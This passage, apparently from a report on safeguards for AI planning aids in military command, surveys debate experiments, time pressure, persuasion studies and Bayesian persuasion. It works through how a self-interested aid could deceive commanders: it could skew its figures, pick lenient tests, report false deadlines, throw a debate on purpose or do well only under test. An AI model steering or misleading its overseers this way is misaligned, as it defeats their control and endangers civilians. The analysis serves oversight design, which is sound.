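*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) made the same comparison with 121 claims about COVID-19. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used little-known subjects in science and technology, and about half of its judges began with a false belief about the subject.

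The table shows how often judges were right. Where there are two starting figures, the first is for judges who then heard one adviser and the second is for those who then read a debate.

| Judges and task | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
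| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| People, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

The adviser in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it easy for debate to outperform. Rahman and colleagues found that about half of the judges who started out right changed their minds when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Debate's advantage was large among people with mainstream views (71 percent against 56 percent), but among sceptics it was less than 5 points and could be due to chance.

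The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The rise from 41 to 58 percent is statistically significant, but that group started lower and had more room to improve. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups' final scores.

Adding an opponent helps less when the adviser is usually right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of task. In one comparison, the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges found the adviser about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges did a little worse if the adviser was right and much better if it was wrong. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate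 overall with the adviser alone.

Debate is therefore most useful to a commander whose aid is often wrong or has its own aims, and it may slightly reduce the value of a good aid.

### What the judge cannot see

Debate helped mostly when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers when only the debaters could read the article. It helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information. Judges who could read the article did best. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges with the full story were right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent through debate.

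A commander who can read the original report in five minutes should probably do that rather than read an argument about it. Debate makes more sense for a week of drone video or thousands of intercepted messages. Even then, a separate program should confirm that each quoted message or image exists. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

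Debate sometimes helps a judge who sees everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming problems and logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution. A critic model then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The critic's response raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

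The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion and checked less than it had without a critic. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A headquarters might therefore get most of the benefit from one written objection, as long as somebody checks it.

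### Who should judge, and how long the arguments should be

Replacing the human judge with an AI model gives less reliable results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

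Several human judges did better than one. When people read the debate and voted separately, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Officers who judge a debate should therefore add a confidence level to the verdicts they write down before any discussion.

Another danger is that a model trained against a judge can learn what impresses the judge instead of what is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the model trained without an opponent, its solutions earned rising marks but became less accurate. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7 percent, compared with 72.6) and stayed near its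 peak for longer.

In early trials, however, the critic learned that long criticisms swayed the judge, and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but cut off some useful explanation. People may not be swayed by length as that judge was, but a word limit takes a headquarters little effort to impose and also shortens the reading.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and note that it arose without prompting in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

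Suppose the aid supports the claim "this strike will kill no civilians" with 100 steps about walls, timings and sensors, all of which must be true for the argument to work. One step is false, but nobody knows which, and checking each step takes a specialist a day. The opponent has to choose one step to challenge, and if it chooses at random, it will pick a sound step 99 times out of 100. The commander then has that step checked, finds nothing wrong and sides with the aid.

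Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different kind of debate to deal with this. One model, the *prover*, breaks the claim into steps. The other, the *estimator*, only gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a step where the estimator's figure is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

In a simplified version of the example, the estimator gives every step a 97 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is

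0.97^100 ≈ 5 percent.

A prover who doesn't know where the flaw lies can't reliably show that any of these figures is far off, so the estimator wins.

The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. Even if all 100 steps were true, the estimator's small doubts about each would bring the argument's estimated probability down to 5 percent. An argument is less vulnerable to such doubts if it doesn't depend on every step. Suppose a claim holds as long as at least two of three independent reports are right, and each report has a 90 percent chance of being right. The claim then has a 97 percent chance of being true, and lowering each report's chance by 3 points reduces the claim's chance only to 95 percent.

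These sturdier arguments are called *stable*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved that an honest estimator can on average beat a false argument, stable or not, without much more computing power than the prover. Three of the team found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proofs don't show that officers or today's models would estimate the probabilities well. Even so, a commander has good reason to prefer a case built on several independent reports to one long chain of reasoning.

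Other researchers have tried to make the judge's job easier. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a judge may need to inspect only a small part of a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can check. That could save a commander time, but cooperating models might also agree to leave something out.

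### AI as devil's advocate to a group

A model can also argue against people. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model that played devil's advocate in groups where some members had less power than others. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing. But its effect on decisions was subtle, and some junior members doubted it was worth the mental effort. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also explore AI support for outnumbered members of a group.

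An AI critic's instructions determine what it can contribute. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the model identifies the job applicant that a group favours, picks a rival and argues for that rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. This gives the group an alternative to consider, but only from its existing applicants, so the model cannot point out that a better candidate was left off the shortlist.

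### Winning with a plan that is not on the list

Most debate experiments have the same limit, because the debaters argue over answers that the researchers supplied. Debate in this form tests how the options are presented, but like a red team told only to find weaknesses, it would not produce the missing plan to follow the target to open ground.

The 2018 proposal also let debaters name options themselves, without a supplied list. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first debater answers Alaska and the second Bali. The first then objects that a passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first debater's only safe opening is the best destination, because the opponent can beat any other by naming a better one.

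The first debater is in effect claiming that

there is a plan x such that, for every plan y, the commander likes x at least as much as y.

If the opposing advocate can only name plans from the aid's list, a win for the aid's favourite shows only that it is the best listed plan. If the opponent can name any feasible plan, a single better one defeats the favourite, whether or not the aid listed it. A headquarters could therefore let the opponent win by naming any feasible plan that the commander prefers to the aid's favourite.

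In the running example, the commander's ideal level of force is 40 and the feasible plans are at 20, 45, 70, 85 and 95. The aid lists the last three and argues for 70. The opponent can win with the best plan, at 45, but also with the plan at 20 or a version of the aid's plan trimmed to 69. The rule rewards the opponent for proposing a better plan than the aid's, which may be much easier than finding the best one.

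Having both models name a plan simultaneously would push them towards the plan at 45, because neither would see the plan it had to beat. But, as with rival generators, a model that puts more weight on force than on winning might still name 70.

The rule would also reward attractive plans that cannot work, such as a capture tonight by a unit 300 kilometres away. The aid has a reason to expose such a plan, and a staff officer should confirm that any new plan is feasible before the commander gives a verdict. The opponent, like a human devil's advocate, also needs to be free to say that it found nothing better. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were similarly free to agree with a solution.

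Under the original rules, a debater who switches answers partway through loses, so a model that thinks of a better plan in the third round does best not to mention it. That may be sensible in training, but a headquarters should accept the late plan and start a new debate about it.

Nobody seems to have tested the rule. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues left for future work even a free choice between two given answers, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study offered no solutions of their own. A test would be fairly simple. Experts would choose the best plan for each of a set of past decisions. The organisers would remove that plan from the aid's list, and could then run debates with and without the rule and count how often the missing plan reached the commander.

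### Debaters that are copies of one model

The opponent can name only plans it can think of. Khan, Rahman and Carro, each with colleagues, measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues favoured identical debaters because a much stronger one might tell lies the weaker one could not refute. But a copy of the aid will probably miss many of the plans the aid missed, since even different models often make the same errors.

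A copy of a self-interested aid may also share its goal, and could lose the debate on purpose by attacking only small faults in the favoured plan and never mentioning the better one. The reward for winning discourages this during training, but a finished model used in a headquarters may get no such reward. Khan and colleagues caution that their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models.

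Using a different model as the opponent reduces both problems but brings back the risk of a mismatch. There is some evidence that different models can debate usefully. Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models, and the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. To check for a mismatch, a headquarters could run each debate twice, with the models swapping sides. If a plan wins only when the stronger model defends it, the win is better evidence of that model's debating skill than of the plan's merit.

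## Which safeguards survive when there is little time?

Running a debate between two AI systems twice, so that they can swap sides, takes time that a commander may not have. If the target will leave in five minutes, the commander must either skip a ten-minute check or let the target go. Time pressure also changes how people use the aid.

### What deadlines do to people with an aid

The FDA expects automation bias to be worse in emergencies. In a 2004 article that the agency cites on this bias, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued that people tend not to look for information that contradicts a computer's solution, and that time pressure can strengthen this habit. Later experiments mostly support this, but the harm depends on how good the decision aid is.

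In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people use sets of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants worked against two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. Each prescription scored 100 for the best medicine and 50 for the second-best.

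| When the advice appeared | Followed poor advice: no timers, timers | Seconds per alien: no timers, timers | Average score: no timers, timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41%, 59% | 76, 41 | 77, 74 |
| After a first answer | 36%, 44% | 79, 55 | 79, 76 |
| Never | – | 86, 44 | 66, 51 |

The timers made people who saw the advice before answering much more likely to follow it when it was poor. Answering before seeing the advice gave some protection but took 14 seconds longer per alien. The two groups with advice had nearly the same scores because the AI was usually right. People without advice lost 15 points under time pressure, so switching off a decent aid in an emergency would be a poor safeguard. If the aid is self-interested, how often people follow poor advice matters more than their average score.

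Specialists are affected too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI helped overall, but in about 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Under time pressure this happened no more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments had mixed results, with some finding less reliance under pressure.

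*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment with conditions closer to those in a headquarters. Sixteen people, mostly students, matched missiles to missions. In one of two sessions, new orders reversed all the priorities with 90 seconds left. The change doubled the odds that participants used the automatic planner, with no measurable loss of performance. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. People may forget an unfamiliar safeguard in the same way, so a headquarters should practise its checks under time pressure.

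Staff who always train to decide as fast as possible may skip the slow checks even when they have time. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared.

### Commanders who do not compare options

Many of the safeguards assume that the chooser compares several plans. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found that experienced fire commanders seldom do. They interviewed 26 officers, with 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers compared options at fewer than 12 percent of these points, and made 132 of the decisions in under a minute.

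In most cases the officer recognised a familiar kind of fire and knew the usual response. As the USDA Forest Service describes the research, the officers quickly thought of one option, checked whether it would work and went ahead if it seemed to. Many denied making any decision. Klein and colleagues called this process *recognition-primed decision making*.

Navy crews reported something similar. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* analysed 183 decisions described by 31 people who had served with Aegis, a ship's air-defence system. They arrived at 95 percent of their courses of action through recognition.

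Both studies rely on people's memories, and a person may briefly consider an alternative and then forget it. Klein and colleagues also set out to describe how the officers decided, not to judge how well. They looked for cases in which an officer chose from options supplied by someone else but found none, so an aid that presents a list gives such commanders an unfamiliar task. They may treat the list as they treat their own ideas and take the first plan that looks workable.

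The order of the list would then matter more. In the earlier example, the aid's plan was approved in 15 of 100 decisions only because it was listed first, and shuffling the list cut that to 5. If hurry makes the commander four times as likely to take the top plan regardless of merit, shuffling cuts the number from 60 to 20. But hurry also makes an honest aid's ranking more valuable, so a headquarters needs to know beforehand how good the ranking is.

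### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software teams had two weeks to build planning tools. In the second experiment, military staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather.

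The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable and reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading all the solutions to one problem, at three minutes each, would take about 15 hours.

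Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment, the machines took less than a minute and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The scenario was also of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the staff had few familiar patterns to recognise. The simulation did not fully include weather, which Claude used for its example of a subtle error, although organisers added some effects by hand, such as closed airfields.

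Even with those reservations, the results weaken the case for making people write every plan themselves when time is short, though they do not show whether any tool's list of options was complete.

### The argument over tempo in the Iran war

By 2026 speed had become a selling point, and the Pentagon promised that Agent Network would give commanders options within seconds. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as they could have before the system existed. In a March statement quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always decide what to shoot.

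On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's argument that the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. American responsibility would not in itself show that an AI system chose the school, or that anyone approved the strike hastily.

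According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that AI leaves people less time to intervene. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A useful answer would include how many minutes a person spent on each target, which can't be worked out from the daily number of targets alone. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but seven reviewers on duty at all times could spend about ten minutes on each. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets long before.

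Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. When many targets arrive quickly, this mostly depends on having enough reviewers. Extra reviewers help less with a single target that is about to move, because one person still has to read the evidence and decide.

### What people can prepare beforehand

The next table sorts the safeguards by when people do the work. The times are rough estimates, based on three minutes to read a plan and the time for human planning in the Air Force experiments.

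| Safeguard | Time needed at the moment of choice | What people can do in advance | What remains if they skip the live part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | Write and test the shuffle | All of it |
| Tests of the aid | None | Try it on past and invented cases, and limit its use | All of it, in situations like those tested |
| Criteria and weights | A minute to check that they still fit | Nearly everything | Criteria that may not suit the case |
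| Contingency plans written by people | 3 minutes per plan | Draft them and have lawyers review them | An independent option, if the screen shows it automatically |
| Several AI generators | Seconds to run, 3 minutes per plan to read | Give them separate data and guaranteed places on the list | A fuller list that nobody may read |
| One rejected plan chosen by a fixed rule | 3 minutes | Write the rule | A plan on the screen that the commander may ignore |
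| Random sample of 20 rejected plans | An hour | Build the sampling program | A later review, which can improve only later decisions |
| Written objection from a second AI | A minute or two to check | Test the critic and cap its length | An unchecked objection |
| New plans from a separate cell | 15 to 20 minutes | Assign officers and give them their own data | Nothing new, only the contingency plans |
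| Devil's advocate or red team | 5 minutes to several hours | Attack the standing plans and the aid's habits | Objections to earlier plans |
| Structured analysis | 10 minutes to several hours | List the kinds of option and the usual assumptions | A checklist |

Contingency plans are the only safeguard here that can put a human-written option on the screen immediately. In the running example, where the commander's ideal level of force is 40, a standing plan at 25, written last month for a similar case, would lower the highest level the aid can obtain from 70 to 55. The plan must still be feasible, and a program outside the aid's control should check this. Otherwise the aid could remove the plan by reporting that a bridge is down.

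Commanders under pressure seem likely to use such plans. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) observed in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that naval officers usually assessed a situation and then picked from responses planned in advance. Their prototype display therefore showed the planned responses to each approaching aircraft or ship, with the best time for each action.

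Developers can use tests to find and fix faults that no one would have time to find during an operation. In the second DASH experiment, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. CSET also advises commanders to decide beforehand when and where units may use an aid, to make operators pass an examination before lethal operations, and to recertify units regularly. Tests of the aid should include deadlines, because an unhurried test might miss faults that appear under time pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced language models leaned strongly towards escalation when time was short.

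### Buying time

A commander can sometimes make time for the slower safeguards by first taking a step that is easy to undo. The system designed by Morrison and colleagues lists the assumptions behind its judgement that an aircraft is a threat, for example that it carries weapons. The captain can then send a friendly aircraft to check. In the targeting example, a drone could follow the target while two officers draft another plan.

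Such steps have drawbacks. The drone may be needed elsewhere, and the target may notice it. A step that looks reversible can also provoke an enemy who does not know that it is only a precaution.

A headquarters could also slow only the decisions it cannot undo. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes compulsory human verification for lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. Moving a supply convoy would not need the same check. Swaroop and colleagues offer some evidence for slowing people selectively. When participants who tended to over-rely on the AI had to answer first, their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure rose from 55 to 70 percent. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers knew which puzzles were hard, whereas a headquarters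 often would not know which decisions are.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose that 4 of 100 proposed strikes are aimed at the wrong people and would kill ten civilians each. A ten-minute check catches half of these mistakes and saves 20 lives. Suppose also that each genuine target that escapes during the check later kills two people. The check then saves lives overall only if fewer than ten escape. Hardly any would be lost if the targets were buildings, but dozens might escape if they were mobile rocket launchers. A single waiting period for every strike would therefore be too long for some targets and needlessly short for others.

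Someone other than the aid should confirm the deadline, because an aid that steers users toward one plan could make approval more likely by reporting that the target is about to leave.

One of Klein's fire officers led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. Having to consult a colleague first could have killed them, but a rule that slowed only irreversible choices would have let him act, because the crew could have gone back in.

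The hardest cases are both urgent and irreversible. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for an attacking aircraft. A captain in that position may have no time to send anyone to look, and could lose the ship by waiting if the threat is real. In response to the disaster, the Navy began the research by Morrison and colleagues, whose display shows the evidence for and against the current assessment on the same screen. In simulations with eight expert teams, an earlier version helped crews identify critical contacts sooner, take more defensive actions against imminent threats, and talk less to clarify what was happening.

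## What could a capable aid still get round?

A display of the evidence for and against a judgement helps a captain only if someone has chosen the evidence fairly, and a capable aid with aims of its own might be choosing it. Such an aid could have three advantages: it may know which safeguards a headquarters uses, supply the facts and forecasts behind every score, and be able to predict what the commander will accept. Some safeguards work despite all three, but others rely on the usually unstated assumption that the aid is trying to help.

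### When the aid knows about the check

A safeguard can work even when the aid knows about it. The commander's ideal is 40, and the standing plan that officers wrote in advance is at 25. An aid that doesn't know about the standing plan offers 70, so the commander picks 25. An aid that knows about it offers 55. Both results are 15 from the ideal. Random order doesn't need to be secret either, because knowing that a separate program will shuffle the list doesn't tell the aid which plan will come first.

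Checks that look for a particular feature are weaker, because an aid that knows about them can include the feature without serving its purpose. If a rule demands three options, the aid can include some that aren't serious. If a form has a row for waiting, the aid can fill it with something worse than its best version of waiting. An aid that could tell tests on past cases from real operations might do well only in the tests.

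### When the aid supplies the figures

Even when criteria and weights are set in advance, the resulting ranking is only as reliable as the scores. In the earlier example, the commander's weights gave 73.5 points to following the target, 66.5 to a raid and 60 to an immediate strike. The aid could slightly skew four of the scores behind these totals.

| Figure | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
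| Strike: expected civilian deaths | 8 | 6.5 |
| Follow: chance of success | 60% | 55% |
| Follow: expected civilian deaths | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follow: expected own casualties | 1 | 1.5 |

The strike now scores 67.5, the raid still scores 66.5, and the plan to follow the target drops to 65.25. This reverses the order, although each change is small enough to pass for honest uncertainty. An officer who corrected only the strike's figure would put the raid first, and the commander would still miss the best plan.

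Comparing forecasts with results afterwards catches only part of this. If the strike goes ahead, people may be able to count the dead, but they won't learn what would have happened if they had followed the target instead, and three of the four wrong figures are about that plan. So someone independent of the aid has to estimate the figures for the rival plans too, before the decision.

*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports a simulation of financial decisions in which governing selection from outside the AI agent stopped every attempt to manipulate the order of options. Attempts to manipulate scores still succeeded in roughly 75 to 83 percent of runs.

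### When every figure is true

An aid that never reports anything false can still steer a commander who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a military plan.

Suppose the commander thinks a plan is 30 percent likely to be sound and will adopt it if that chance reaches 50 percent. The aid's goal is to get the plan adopted, whether or not it is sound. It chooses which test to run, for example which simulation to use, and reports the result truthfully. The commander knows exactly how the test works.

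Out of 100 such plans, 30 are sound. The commander adopts no plans without a test, and only the 30 sound ones with a perfect test. The aid can get more plans adopted with a lenient test that passes all 30 sound plans and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A plan that passes is then exactly 50 percent likely to be sound, which is enough for the commander to adopt all 60.

No test can do better, because the commander's belief after the test must still average 30 percent:

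0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The 40 percent of plans that fail are certainly unsound, and the 60 percent that pass are as doubtful as the commander will tolerate. In general,

largest share adopted = initial belief ÷ belief needed to adopt,

as long as the initial belief is the smaller of the two. If it isn't, the commander would adopt the plan untested, and the aid does best to run no test at all. A headquarters should therefore require one.

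With the lenient test, the commander makes the right decision on 70 plans out of 100, correctly rejecting 40 and correctly adopting 30. Rejecting every plan without testing it would also be right 70 times, so the test doesn't benefit the commander. The whole benefit goes to the aid, as it does to the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Reviewers who sampled the plans that the aid failed would find no mistakes, because all 40 are unsound. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar point about a car salesman who frankly tells some buyers that a car is not for them, which makes the other buyers more willing to buy. An aid that readily condemns some plans may therefore look honest when it is not.

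### What limits the result

The commander can demand more certainty before adopting a plan.

| Belief needed to adopt | Plans adopted out of 100 | Unsound plans among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

The aid also has to know where the commander's threshold lies. Suppose the aid thinks it is equally likely to be 50 or 75 percent. A test designed for 50 percent gets 60 adoptions from a commander with the lower threshold and none from one with the higher, or 30 on average. A test designed for 75 percent gets 40 from either. The aid therefore chooses the stricter test, and a commander who would have settled for 50 percent is right 90 times out of 100 instead of 70.

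Writing criteria in advance creates a problem, because an aid that reads them learns what it has to satisfy. A headquarters could tell the aid its aims but withhold the required level of certainty. The aid might still work out that level from a long record of past decisions, which is a reason to limit its access to the record too. A drawback of withholding this information is that an honest aid would waste some places in its list of options on plans the commander was never going to accept.

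Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge would gain from even a little extra information after a finding against the defendant. A commander's gain from an extra check depends on whether the aid expects it. Suppose an officer independently examines every plan that passes the aid's test, and catches half of the unsound ones without rejecting any sound ones. If the aid did not expect this, the officer removes 15 unsound plans and the commander is right 85 times.

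An aid that expects the officer's check can choose an even more lenient test that passes 60 of the 70 unsound plans. The officer then catches 30 and misses 30, and the commander is back to being right 70 times. The aid cannot fully offset a check that catches 80 percent. Even if it let every plan through, only 14 unsound ones would get past the check, and the commander would be right 86 times.

A more direct remedy is to let someone else choose the test, since the whole result depends on the aid choosing it. The aid may also be unable to find a test with exactly the right error rate.

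The other assumptions limit how far the aid can steer the commander. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the aid could gain no more from any other way of communicating, provided the commander starts from the same beliefs and draws correct conclusions. The 60 percent is therefore the most the aid can achieve when the commander reasons carefully and knows how the test works. An aid could exceed it if the commander mistook the lenient test for a strict one or believed a false report.

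### How strongly can AI influence people?

People do not revise their beliefs as neatly as the commander in the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. On a 100-point scale, AI models moved people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, where people could donate money from a real £1 bonus, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

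The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A word limit should therefore weaken an aid's influence without removing it, since those debaters still moved opinion by almost 10 points.

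In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. But people may not inspect them well. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a conversation partner's claims that were inaccurate and whether people thought the partner had made things up. The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a commander may decide within minutes of the conversation.

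Covert influence in everyday use looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for general use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

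The gap is partly explained by how few opportunities the chatbot had to influence people. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to influence never saw the message. A commander consults an aid about the decision it might steer, so the aid has an opportunity in every conversation. But even the people who saw the chatbot's message were influenced far less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.

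In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book from a catalogue, a situation closer to the commander's. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, so people would choose one of these about 20 percent of the time by chance. The last column shows the share of books people named as promoted that actually were, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

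| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| High place in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in a chat | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI argued for them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

How the options were described influenced choices far more than their order did, so controlling the order would have left most of the AI's influence in place. The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect commanders by telling them that an aid may be slanted. Hiding its intent reduced the AI's influence by about 20 points, but people still chose the options it favoured at twice the rate expected by chance. Choosing a free book is much less serious than approving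 a strike, and readers had little reason to check what the AI told them.

Some evidence points the other way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by Maier, Wong and colleagues, people found AI advisers more convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Both are reasons to doubt that any given percentage would carry over to a headquarters, but they are weaker reasons to leave a commander alone with an aid that has a goal and a long time to talk.

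### The commoner case

Most aids that mislead a commander will probably do so because they are flawed, like the Air Force planning tools that sometimes chose a sensor unsuited to the weather. Simpler checks are often enough for these aids. A flawed aid does not loosen its own test of plans when an officer starts checking the results, so the check that caught half of the unsound plans remains fully effective. Random samples of rejected plans and tests on past cases work for the same reason.

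Treating every aid as an opponent would also mean losing useful help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reports that a system trained to decide when to show people supporting information led to better decisions on benchmark data than showing everything or nothing, though its advantage with real users varied by task.

The line between the two kinds of aid is not always clear, however. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six language models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then put the questions to them. When a user mentioned leaning against the model's side, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the critical replies, 85 percent did not mention that the model held a view. Nobody had told the models to steer users, and the size of the effect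 varied widely between them.

Asking the models to argue each side would have missed the slant, because all six could do so at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues found it by comparing the help the models gave on the same question to users who leaned in opposite directions. A headquarters could run the same test on its own aid in an afternoon. Velez and colleagues also recommend outside audits, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, though a plan that an aid left out would not appear there.

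I think the simpler checks are the sensible place to start for routine decisions. They are less adequate where a bad plan would kill people, because a commander usually cannot tell from a list of options which kind of aid produced it. The table starts with the safeguards that need the aid to cooperate, followed by those that rely on a source the aid does not control.

| Safeguard | Needs the aid's cooperation? | What it rests on | What the aid can still influence |
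|---|---|---|---|
| Required list of several options | Yes | The aid including serious rivals | Which plans appear |
| Reasons for rejected plans | Yes | A complete log and honest reasons | What goes into the log |
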